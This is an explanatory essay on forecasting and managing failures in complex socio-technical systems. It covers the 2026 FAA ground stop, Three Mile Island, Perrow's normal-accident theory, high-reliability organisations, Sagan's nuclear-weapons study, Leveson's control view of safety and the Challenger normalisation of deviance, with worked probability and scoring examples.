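# Predicting and managing failures in complex systems, and what carries over to advanced AI

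## What it means to predict a failure

A complex system has many interacting parts, so nobody can work out what the whole will do by studying the parts one at a time. Power stations, banks, spacecraft and air traffic control networks are examples. They are also socio-technical systems, meaning that their behaviour depends on machines, people, organisations and rules acting together. Serious failures in them are rare, but a small fault can spread a long way. Engineers, sociologists and statisticians have spent decades studying why it is so hard to predict what will fail and when, and how some industries have kept serious failures rare or made them survivable. Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, raises the question of how much of what people learned from reactors, aircraft and banks also applies to it.

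### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, halted almost every departure in the country for more than four hours. A technician from L3Harris, the defence contractor that operates the FAA's telecommunications network, had been replacing an old copper line with optical fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that the network began to receive about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and that the load made older equipment unstable. Radar and radio links faltered at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. The trouble started at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. By 3:54, according to AVweb's *Nationwide Ground Stop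 Amid ATC Communications Problems*, the FAA had ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft on the ground from taking off. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came, and all landed safely.

L3Harris and other companies had done this work "thousands of times", Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said two days later, according to MeriTalk. The cause of the failure was still in dispute in early December. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that a first attempt at the installation had failed on 21 October. When the contractor came back on 13 November, the technician did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the new router from configuring itself properly. He forced the change through and set off a cascade on the backup copper line, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind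 November national ground stop* (2026). ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reported that Bedford's "bad installation" was only a preliminary root cause.

L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which years of testing had not revealed. Duffy told senators that the equipment was sound, that the vendor had configured it wrongly, and that L3Harris had not yet handed over its logs of the outage, as Ryan reported in *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the newly installed device, maintained that the device had worked exactly as configured, according to Burke (2026) in *L3Harris Technologies*. These accounts may all describe parts of one chain of events. Their sources all had something at stake, since both companies faced blame and the administration was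 asking Congress for about $50 billion. Three weeks after the event, people with access to the equipment could give only a provisional account of how it happened, and a forecaster in October had much less information than they did.

### Five claims a forecaster might make

A system fails when it stops doing what people rely on it to do. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm if other things also go wrong, and an accident is an unintended event that does the harm. When the network failed on 13 November, the hazard was thousands of aircraft flying with patchy radar and radio coverage. The feared accident, a collision, did not happen. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. The simplest measure multiplies the two, so a 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million counts as an expected loss of $5 million a year. This measure is convenient, but it treats frequent small losses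 and a rare ruinous one as equal when the expected loss is the same.

People who call a failure "predictable" may mean that it was possible, or that one could say how often such failures happen, how this one would happen, when it would happen, or how much damage it would do. The evidence available before 13 November supported some of these claims much more strongly than others.

It was public knowledge that a fault in the network could disrupt flights over a wide area. A telecommunications outage in 2009 had delayed more than 800 flights, and the Transportation Department's inspector general later concluded that the FAA had not supervised the contractor adequately, according to Hindustan Times' *FAA outage puts decades of delayed air traffic upgrades under renewed scrutiny*. *Air Traffic Control* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress,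 reports that in 2023 the FAA rated 51 of its 138 systems as unsustainable, for reasons that included outdated functions and a lack of spare parts. Such a rating is close to a vulnerability assessment, which is a claim that a system would fail under certain conditions, with no prediction of when those conditions will occur. These claims can be well founded and very useful to an engineer, but they are hard to prove wrong, because a long period without a failure does not refute them.

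The frequency of a failure is estimated from a base rate, which is how often an event happens per unit of time or use in a comparable class of cases. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which cases are comparable. Between September 2001 and the morning of 13 November 2026, US flight departures had stopped nationwide twice. The first stop followed the terrorist attacks of 11 September, and only the second, in January 2023, was a technical failure. One technical stop in 25 years is a rate of about 4% a year. Another that day made two in less than four years, as Funk pointed out in *Scrutiny of FAA intensifies after communications meltdown leads to nationwide grounding* (2026). Counting only from 2023 gives a rate of about one every two years.

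Counting by installation gives yet another estimate. L3Harris had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control, and installers had put this particular device into the FAA network at least 68 times without trouble, according to WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress*. The 68 installations are more relevant because they involved the same device, but they are weak evidence that it was safe. If each installation had a 1% chance of bringing down the network, all 68 would still succeed about half the time (0.99^68 ≈ 0.5). A careful forecaster could have put the yearly chance of a nationwide technical stop at a few per cent, with a wide margin on either side.

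The warnings were partly right about the path to the failure. In September 2026, GAO published *Air Traffic Control Systems*, an audit of the FAA's plan to replace its ageing equipment by the end of 2028. GAO faulted the agency for running more than 11,000 upgrade projects without a master schedule and wrote that the haste risked "excessive disruptions to air traffic control operations", as Scripps News' *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control* reported after the stop. GAO also mentioned ground stops, but in the passage Dickerson quoted in a Substack note, it described them as a result of leaving controllers on outdated systems that are prone to failure, whereas the trouble that day started with the replacement work.

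How well anyone could have foreseen the path depends on how finely one describes it. The 2023 stop began when contract workers accidentally deleted files from the database behind the notices that alert pilots to hazards, as Schaper reported in *Grounded flights were the result of employees deleting critical files, FAA says* (2023). Deleted files and a flood of connection attempts have nothing in common as component failures, but the two events look alike when described more coarsely, since in both a contractor was maintaining an old system and a local mistake had national effects. A forecaster could have predicted that coarse path, which would have justified some precautions. The FAA did maintenance at major facilities mostly at night but at remote sites usually by day, which suggests that its planners did not expect a radio site in Arkansas to disturb control centres across the country.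 They underestimated what engineers call tight coupling, a lack of slack that lets a disturbance in one part reach the next before anyone can intervene.

Nobody could have known the date, because it depended on a failed attempt in October, on when the contractor returned, and on a line fault that the technician himself had not noticed. A 4% yearly chance spread evenly over the calendar gives any one day odds of about 1 in 9,000, and no public information would have moved the odds for 13 November far from that. When officials talk about timing, they often use terms that nobody can check. In testimony prepared for 2 December, Duffy called further outages "very possible" in the "near term" unless the country invested at once, according to Reuters' *US could face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says* (2026). That statement gives no probability and no end date.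 A dated forecast gives the probability that a particular failure will happen within a stated period, such as a 10% chance that a telecommunications fault halts departures nationwide before 1 January 2028. Anyone can check on that date whether the failure happened.

The severity of a failure includes both harm to people and disruption to schedules. Harm to people was easier to foresee, because controllers have standing procedures for emptying the airspace when data feeds become unreliable, which Regroup Playbook calls "draining" the sky. The procedures worked, though some radio frequencies and radar feeds stayed up throughout, and a complete loss would have been a much harder test. The disruption was harder to predict. In 2023 a stop of about 90 minutes forced airlines to cancel more than 1,300 flights. The 2026 stop lasted roughly three times as long, and operators cancelled about 12,462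 flights that day, more than nine times as many, although the FAA did not attribute every cancellation to the stop. A forecast that scaled up the 2023 cancellations in proportion to the length of the stop would have been far too low.

### Scoring a forecaster

The quality of forecasts with numbers and dates depends on two properties, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predicted, so that about 10% of the events they gave a 10% probability happen. They discriminate well if they gave higher probabilities to the things that failed than to the things that did not.

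A hypothetical network has 100 sites, 20 old and 80 new. Over a year, 10 sites fail, 6 of the old ones and 4 of the new. Three people made forecasts in January.

| Forecaster | Probability for each old site | Probability for each new site | Calibrated? | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 10% | Yes | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| Ben | 30% | 5% | Yes | 0.72 | 0.080 |
| Clara | 90% | 60% | No | 0.72 | 0.394 |

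The discrimination column gives the chance that a randomly chosen site that failed had a higher predicted probability of failure than a randomly chosen site that did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.50. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for failure, 0 for no failure), so lower is better.

Anna knows only the base rate, so her numbers are right on average but don't help decide where to send an inspector. Clara's numbers are much too high, but she ranks the sites exactly as Ben does. An operator who could make only 20 inspections would visit the same 20 sites using either Clara's or Ben's forecasts, and would reach 6 of the 10 that were going to fail. But an insurer who set premiums by Clara's numbers would charge far too much.

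An average score also barely penalizes complacency when failures are rare. A fourth person who gave every site a probability of zero would get a Brier score of 0.100, hardly worse than Anna's. The gap between their scores is the square of the failure rate, so at a rate of 4% it shrinks to 0.0016. This is one reason why people who judge warnings also count missed events and false alarms separately.

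Calibration also takes a long time to check when failures are rare. Suppose one forecaster put the yearly chance of a nationwide technical stop at 4% and another put it at 8%. The stop of 13 November is consistent with both forecasts. Over a century, the first forecaster would expect four stops and the second eight, and a count of five or six would be plausible under either forecast.

### When forecasts are good

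Forecasts of tomorrow's rain are good mostly because of the conditions meteorologists work under, rather than their talent. They forecast for thousands of places every day, so they have many comparable cases to learn from, and they know by the next evening whether they were right. The physics of clouds does not change from one year to the next, and the forecast does not affect the weather.

The ground stop met these conditions poorly. There had been many installations but few nationwide failures, which were what needed forecasting. Feedback seemed quick but may have been misleading. The FAA identified two possible sources of the flood, one of them a radar facility in Amarillo, Texas, where new equipment had been installed about three weeks earlier. Until that Friday, the installation had presumably been considered a success. The mechanism was also changing, because L3Harris had converted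 more than 70% of the planned lines from copper to fibre, so the network was different by the time the latest device was installed.

People respond to both failures and warnings by changing the system. After the stop, technicians disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers, L3Harris requested a software change from a manufacturer, and the FAA began to review when it schedules such work. The base rate up to November therefore describes a network that has since changed somewhat. Similarly, if Congress responds to Duffy's warning by paying for the new equipment and no outage follows, observers will struggle to tell whether the warning was a false alarm or helped prevent an outage.

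Other fields fail to meet these conditions for different reasons. Nuclear engineers have few severe reactor accidents to count, and spaceflight engineers have few flights of any one design. Programmers change the mechanism with every new version of their software. In finance, depositors and traders who hear a forecast of a crisis act on it, and may cause or prevent the crisis. Climate scientists have only one planet to observe, and some of the changes that worry them most would take decades or longer to unfold.

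## Complex interactions, tight coupling and the dispute over inevitable accidents

A nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and the accident led to the best-known theory of why complex systems fail. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. Researchers at Berkeley then studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, and found that people had run these hazardous technologies for years with few serious accidents. If Perrow was right, an analyst can tell from a system's design alone that it will eventually fail badly, whereas the Berkeley findings suggest that the analyst also has to know how people run it.

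### Three Mile Island

The reactor had two separate loops of water. Water in the primary loop ran through the core, where the nuclear fuel heated it, and high pressure kept it from boiling. In the steam generators, its heat turned water in the secondary loop into steam, which drove a turbine. The pressurizer, a tank of water and steam, kept the pressure in the primary loop steady. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too far.

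At about 4 a.m. on 28 March the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, but a reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown and still needs cooling. Emergency feedwater pumps started, but their water could not reach the steam generators because someone had left two valves closed after a routine test. Fourteen seconds into the accident an operator saw that the emergency pumps were running but missed two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other.

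Pressure in the primary loop rose and the relief valve opened. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water poured out as steam. A lamp in the control room indicated that the valve had closed. The plant had installed this lamp after an earlier failure of the same valve, but the lamp showed only the command sent to the valve, not its actual position. The operators could also check readings from the valve's drain pipe, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, which made those readings unreliable.

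Meanwhile, high-pressure pumps were forcing emergency water into the primary loop. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the core. Designers had seen no need for one because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operators instead judged the level from the pressurizer, where the water was rising even as the core lost water. They feared that the pressurizer would fill completely ("going solid"), which can damage the plant, so they cut back the emergency water. When the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, the operators switched them off. The water level fell and the core overheated.

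President Carter's commission put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow thought this unfair, and his evidence is strong. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the water in a similar accident in 1977. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, also feared going solid. The operators at Three Mile Island had to decide before anyone could know what kind of leak they had. After the accident, the company told plants to keep the water flowing. Another plant did so a few months later, which proved dangerous, and the company moved back towards the old instructions.

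So many alarms were going off that the operators had to silence some of them, and at one point the computer printout was an hour and a half behind events. More than half of the core melted. Perrow wrote in *Accidents, Normal* (2001), an encyclopedia article, that someone who had just arrived, about two hours into the accident, had the insight that saved the rest. According to the NRC, the roughly two million people living nearby received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray.

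### Two dimensions

Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island and thought the operators could easily have handled any one alone. The failures were difficult to handle because they combined. A leak at the top of the pressurizer made the water level there misleading, which led operators to deprive the core of cooling water. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. It tends to be high where parts share components or sit close together, and where people have only indirect information about what is happening.

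The accident also showed tight coupling. The steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas Perrow gave 15 and 30 minutes for two designs by other firms. Reactor operators cannot change the order of the steps, pause the process or replace the cooling water with something else. In 1981 Perrow still used "tightly coupled" as a synonym for "highly interactive". He separated the two ideas in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* and placed different kinds of systems on a grid.

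| | Mostly linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, research firms |

A breakdown halfway along an assembly line stops the work, but it does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, which saves fuel but also lets a fault in one stage spread to the other. Dams are tightly coupled because nobody can pause a collapse, but engineers can understand why one failed. Universities have many unexpected interactions, but they cope because a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

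A normal accident, or system accident, happens when several failures interact unexpectedly in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are very rare. Most accidents, including most in nuclear and chemical plants, are what he called component failure accidents, which people could have prevented by ordinary means.

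### The argument that some accidents are inevitable

Perrow's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a complex system, nobody can list in advance all the ways in which small failures might interact.
2. In a tightly coupled system, people do not have time to understand an unexpected interaction and stop it.
3. The remedies conflict. Unexpected interactions call for decisions by the operators on the spot, while tight coupling calls for fast decisions from the top, by people who can see the whole system.
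4. Over a long enough run, therefore, some accidents will get past every safeguard.

Arithmetic supports the claim about listing interactions. One operator estimated that Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves. A thousand parts make 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion sets of four, and no team could examine them all. But engineers don't need to examine every combination if many of them lead to the same dangerous state, such as a core that is losing water. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had described the main features of this accident in a 1977 memo, including the misleading pressurizer reading and the operators cutting back the water. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins has used such warnings to argue that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident, because competent management could have prevented it. Perrow answered that a warning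 like this stands out only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and nobody had a good system for analysing them. Hopkins seems to be right that this accident was preventable, but that doesn't mean managers could have prevented every other one.

The claim about time fits Three Mile Island less well than one might expect. The steam generators could boil dry within minutes, but the operators had about two hours before the newcomer worked out what was wrong. They lacked a correct picture of the plant, and extra time does little to help people who are confident in a wrong one. Engineers can also change how tightly a system is coupled. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox arranged for its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine did, which made them less dependent on the relief valve. In the ground stop of November 2026, the fault spread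 through the tightly coupled telecommunications network within minutes, but the aircraft still had fuel and places to land, so the system was fairly loosely coupled in the respect that mattered most for people's lives.

Perrow thought the conflict between remedies might be impossible to resolve without redesigning the technology and accepting lower efficiency. *Accidents, Normal* cites Canada's CANDU reactors as reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. He recommended that society redesign, shrink or abandon systems that could kill hundreds of people at once. The Berkeley studies bear directly on whether organisations can escape the conflict through less drastic changes.

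The conclusion about the long run is true, but it leaves out the yearly probability of an accident, which matters most. If each of 100 plants has a yearly probability p of a severe accident, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − (1 − p)^10,000. That is about 63% if p is 1 in 10,000 and about 1% if p is 1 in a million. At either rate, an accident is certain eventually, provided the rate doesn't fall towards zero, and the same is true of dams. The disagreement is therefore over whether good organisation can make p acceptably low in complex, tightly coupled systems.

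### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They described these as high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Roberts proposed that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not.

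Their observations on the carriers are the most direct challenge to Perrow's claim that no organisation can be both centralised and decentralised. A carrier has a strict chain of command, and in quiet periods the crew follows it. When aircraft are landing in quick succession, whoever has the relevant knowledge makes the decisions, and even the most junior sailor on deck can halt operations if they see a danger. Constant training makes this workable because everyone learns the same procedures and knows what the others are trying to do, so decisions made separately tend to fit together.

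Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two organisational psychologists, later drew five practices from this research. The first, preoccupation with failure, means treating small anomalies as symptoms of a problem in the system, as the staff at Three Mile Island might have treated a valve that had leaked for weeks. The second is reluctance to simplify. During the accident, an instrument recorded a sudden spike in pressure, and the operators dismissed it as a likely instrument fault, which was understandable because other instruments were faulty. The third, sensitivity to operations, means keeping track of the actual state of the equipment, including which valves are closed. The fourth, commitment to resilience, means preparing to contain errors and recover from them. The fifth, deference to expertise, means that in an emergency the person who knows most decides, whatever their rank.

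Matching these practices to an accident after the fact is easier than showing that they prevent accidents. The Berkeley group chose its cases because they had good safety records. Testing whether the practices were responsible would also require studying organisations that had them and failed, and others that lacked them and did fine. Perrow made a similar complaint about accident investigators, who blame the conditions they find at the site and never visit the plants where the same conditions caused no accident. His own theory has this problem too, because it grew out of a single accident. The carriers also had ample money and staff, and could practise the same operation many times a day. A company running one large plant under commercial pressure may not be able to copy them.

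The studies show that an organisation can combine central and local control for years at a time, which refutes the strong version of Perrow's claim, but they cannot show that it will do so indefinitely. Rochlin preferred to define these organisations by how they manage risk rather than by how many accidents they have, and some later researchers describe them as "reliability-seeking".

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

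In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces. The case seemed to favour the Berkeley side, because the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no American nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident.

As Perrow tells it, Sagan tested both theories against each incident and found that high-reliability theory fell short. Units often failed to learn from accidents, and some of the lessons they learned made things worse. Sagan attributed much of this to two features of organisations that Perrow had underplayed: people can process only so much information, and groups within an organisation have interests that compete with safety, such as keeping up production or avoiding blame. These interests matter for the Berkeley studies because an organisation learns from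 its errors only if people report them honestly.

Supporters of either theory can claim the near misses as evidence, though, because in each one some safeguards failed and others held. Sagan's research shows convincingly that the nuclear forces were less safe than their clean record suggested. It does not give the probability of an accidental war, and no such war occurred during the Cold War from which anyone could estimate it.

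Sagan also argued that backups can add danger. In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, the site of an American radar station for detecting Soviet missiles. The aircraft was there partly as a backup, to monitor the station so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from an attack. But if one of the bombs had gone off, the explosion and the sudden loss of contact with the station would have looked very much like an attack.

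Suppose a pump fails to start once in every 100 times it is needed. Two such pumps, if they are independent, will both fail once in 10,000 times. If they share a control circuit that disables both once in 500 times, the pair will fail about once in 476 times. This is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. It makes the pair about 21 times worse than two independent pumps, but still almost five times better than a single pump. The second pump would do harm overall only if something else also changed.

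Sagan described three ways this can happen. Backups make a system more complicated, so they can create new kinds of accident. They can also make people less careful, because each worker assumes that another person or device will catch a mistake. And managers may use the extra margin to run the plant faster. If the plant in the example now needs its pumps ten times as often, the pair will fail about twice as often per year as the single pump did.

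The publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. One of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device. When investigators asked about adding a gauge for the water level in the core, a Babcock & Wilcox official was reluctant because he thought it would make other problems worse. Engineers who add a backup should check what else it connects to and how people will behave once they have it, though these cases don't show that backups usually do harm.

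### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

Hopkins and other critics object that Perrow never gave a clear way of measuring his two dimensions. In an electric power grid, for example, operators have some slack when demand is low because they can replace coal power with hydropower. Yet a disturbance in Atlanta can change the frequency of the current in Albany, about 1,300 km away. How tightly coupled the grid is therefore depends on the hour and on which feature one looks at. In its 2019 summary of *Normal Accidents*, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, made the seemingly sensible judgement, without measurement, that many healthcare organisations are complex in Perrow's sense but only hospitals are tightly coupled.

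With loose definitions, people can fit the theory to almost any outcome. A piece on Perrow's book in MIT Technology Review (2000) held that the Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill had "borne out perfectly" his warnings. Perrow himself wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that none of the four was a system accident, since in every case designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. People can also explain away good safety records. Air traffic control became safer, and Perrow attributed part of this to separation rules and narrow routes that made it less tightly coupled. He may well be right, but a critic could fairly ask what record would have counted against the theory. High-reliability theory has the same weakness if its supporters stop counting an organisation as highly reliable as soon as it has a major accident.

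In at least one serious attempt to measure complexity and coupling, Frederick Wolf, partly with Eli Berniker, developed measures for refineries and petrochemical plants and compared them with the plants' accident records. According to Perrow, the results supported and extended his theory. Comparing plants within one industry is probably the best way to test the theory, because they have similar equipment and reporting rules. But this doesn't provide a way to compare a refinery with a hospital or a bank.

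### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies system safety, thinks both sides confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety is a property of the whole system and means that the system does not cause unacceptable harm. Either can exist without the other. For example, a valve that always jams closed is unreliable, but it may be safe if closed is the harmless position.

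The lamp at Three Mile Island was reliable in this sense, since it correctly showed the command sent to the valve. The operators were fairly reliable too, because they followed their training. The design was unsafe because it gave them the wrong information. Leveson's standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. Investigators concluded that the software had probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Legs, sensors and software had each done what their designers had specified. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's defence after the 2026 ground stop, that its device had worked exactly as configured, could be completely true even if the network was unsafe.

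Leveson argues that Perrow looks for combinations of failed parts, although many modern accidents can happen without any part failing. She criticises high-reliability theory for assuming that dependable people and equipment make a system safe. Her own approach treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts write down the conditions that the system must never violate, such as "water always covers the core". They then ask who or what enforces each condition, what information the controller has, and how that information could be wrong. Asking these questions about Three Mile Island quickly reveals that the plant had no gauge for the water level in the core.

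Her distinction is sound, and it explains accidents that a count of broken parts would miss. But her method still depends on listing interactions. Analysts have to think of the unsafe conditions and the ways a controller might be misled, and they can overlook some. The method also does not produce a probability.

### What one can forecast from each theory

Perrow's theory is most useful for ranking systems by how prone they are to normal accidents. An analyst who knows that one plant has more shared components and less slack than another can predict that it will have more of these accidents, and Wolf's work suggests that such predictions do better than chance. The theory doesn't predict when an accident will happen, and it can't predict the exact sequence of failures, because a normal accident by definition follows a sequence that nobody planned for.

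When Perrow went beyond ranking, his forecasts did badly or were impossible to check. In 1981 he wrote that Americans should expect "about sixteen more" serious accidents or near accidents at nuclear plants in the next five years. He did not define a near accident, so two people could count the following five years and get very different totals. The NRC still describes Three Mile Island as the most serious accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power. In 2001 he predicted that the growth of air travel "guarantees catastrophic accidents on a monthly basis". By 2014 airlines were having about one fatal accident per five million departures, a fifth of the rate in the 1980s. At that rate, one fatal accident a month would have required 60 million departures a year, far more than airlines made.

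The theory is even less useful for predicting how severe an accident will be. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, according to *Accidents, Normal*. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as bad. Those releases did less harm because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favourable. A forecaster who knew a great deal about the plants could still be unable to tell which leak would be catastrophic.

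Perrow also came to think that his theory applied better to single systems than to the world as a whole. Many people feared that computers would fail together on 1 January 2000, because older programs stored the year as two digits. Programmers fixed much of the problem beforehand, and the failures that occurred stayed isolated. Perrow took this as evidence that the world was more loosely coupled than he and others had thought.

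High-reliability theory supports a different kind of forecast, about how risk changes over time. If managers cut training, punish people who report errors or stop listening to the operators, the risk should rise even if the equipment stays the same. A regulator who visits many plants could collect the data to test this prediction. But the Berkeley group did not design its original studies to test it, and a good safety record alone cannot show whether the practices that produced the record are still in place.

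Leveson's approach comes closest to forecasting the path an accident will take. In 1978 an engineer using it could have pointed out that if the relief valve stuck open, the lamp would indicate that it was closed, and the operators would have no direct way to check the water around the core. This vulnerability assessment would have been worth acting on even though the engineer could not have predicted when the valve would stick.

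## Organisational drift and warnings that go unheeded

The Tennessee Valley Authority memo of 1977 anticipated the accident at Three Mile Island, but the operators there still had the wrong instructions when it happened two years later. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is typical, because people knew about the hazards behind the best-known disasters and did not act on them. If so, better forecasts alone would not have prevented many of these disasters. Three researchers have explained how competent organisations come to ignore or accept dangers they have been warned about.

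### How a danger becomes normal

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, studied dozens of official inquiries into accidents for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He concluded that a disaster usually follows an incubation period, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate unnoticed or misunderstood. An organisation starts with beliefs about what is dangerous and rules to match. Conditions change, but people miss the signs because the information is scattered between departments, a more obvious problem distracts them, or the complaints come from outsiders whom officials consider ignorant. Then some event makes the danger impossible to ignore, and people revise their beliefs and rules.

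One of Turner's main cases was Aberfan in Wales, where the National Coal Board piled mining waste on a hillside above a school. A local council engineer wrote to the board about the danger in 1963. But the coal industry thought of danger as something that happened underground, and the board had no policy on waste tips. In October 1966 the tip slid down the hill and killed 144 people, 116 of them children.

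Turner's account best explains cases where people overlook a warning. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why people who had studied a warning closely might still accept the danger. She studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets, where rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to form a seal.

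Engineers had designed the joint so that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one. They investigated, decided that the ring had enough margin and a second ring as a backup, and recommended that flights continue. The shuttle kept coming back safely. When they found more erosion, they compared it with the erosion they had already accepted, so the range of damage they considered normal grew. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed from it.

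An organisation can drift into danger without anyone breaking a rule or knowingly gambling with lives. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) list four causes of this drift, and they think something similar is happening at AI companies. Managers are under pressure to keep to a schedule, they treat past success as proof of safety, the division of labour keeps information from the people who decide, and regulators grow too close to the companies they oversee. By 1986 the shuttle programme had reversed the burden of proof, so engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to show it was unsafe.

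### The Challenger seals

On the evening before the launch, with temperatures below freezing in the forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for a delay because they feared that cold would stop the rings from sealing. In a three-hour teleconference, the participants looked mainly at the seven earlier flights on which the rings had suffered damage, at joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F (12°C to 24°C). Damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather, so the role of temperature looked doubtful. Including the 16 flights without damage makes the link between temperature and damage clearer.

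| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 66–81°F | 3 | 16 | 16% |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the strength of the evidence, because it depends on a dividing line chosen after seeing the data. A University of Waterloo teaching text uses the episode to show what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of their data.

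The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used all 23 flights for which data existed. Their method, logistic regression, fits a curve for how the probability of damage changes with temperature. If p is the probability that a given ring suffers damage and T is the temperature in °F, the fitted curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

At 60°F this gives a p of about 0.14, so one would expect damage to about one of the six main rings in these joints. At 31°F, the launch temperature, p is about 0.82 and the expected number is about five. Damage to a main ring did not by itself destroy a shuttle, because gas also had to get past the backup ring. Allowing for this, the statisticians estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F.

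These estimates are less reliable than they look. No shuttle had flown at a joint temperature below 53°F, so the curve extends 22 degrees beyond the data. The statisticians also did the work after the accident had drawn attention to temperature. But the engineers had raised concerns about temperature before the launch, and the data were available that night. NASA was unlikely to ask for such a calculation. Its former head of reliability said that "statistics don't count for anything", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989).

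A 13% risk also means Challenger would probably have returned safely. Managers could then have cited a successful launch at 31°F the next time an engineer worried about the cold.

### Pressure towards the edge

Turner and Vaughan describe how people interpret danger. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial safety, was more interested in what pushes an organisation towards it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond one the company goes bankrupt, beyond another the work becomes too much for the staff, and beyond the third the operation is no longer safe. Managers push away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and workers push away from overload by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move the organisation towards the safety boundary. People constantly try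 small variations in how they work and keep the ones that save money or effort.

Organisations would stop drifting towards the boundary of safe operation if they could see it, but backups tend to hide it. When someone neglects one of several safeguards, nothing happens, because the others still hold. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails once in every 100 times it is needed. All three will fail together once in a million times. If two of them decay until they work only half the time, all three will fail together once in 400 times, which is 2,500 times as often. Yet the plant still has a 78% chance of getting through the next 100 emergencies without an accident, which would give its managers a good record to point to.

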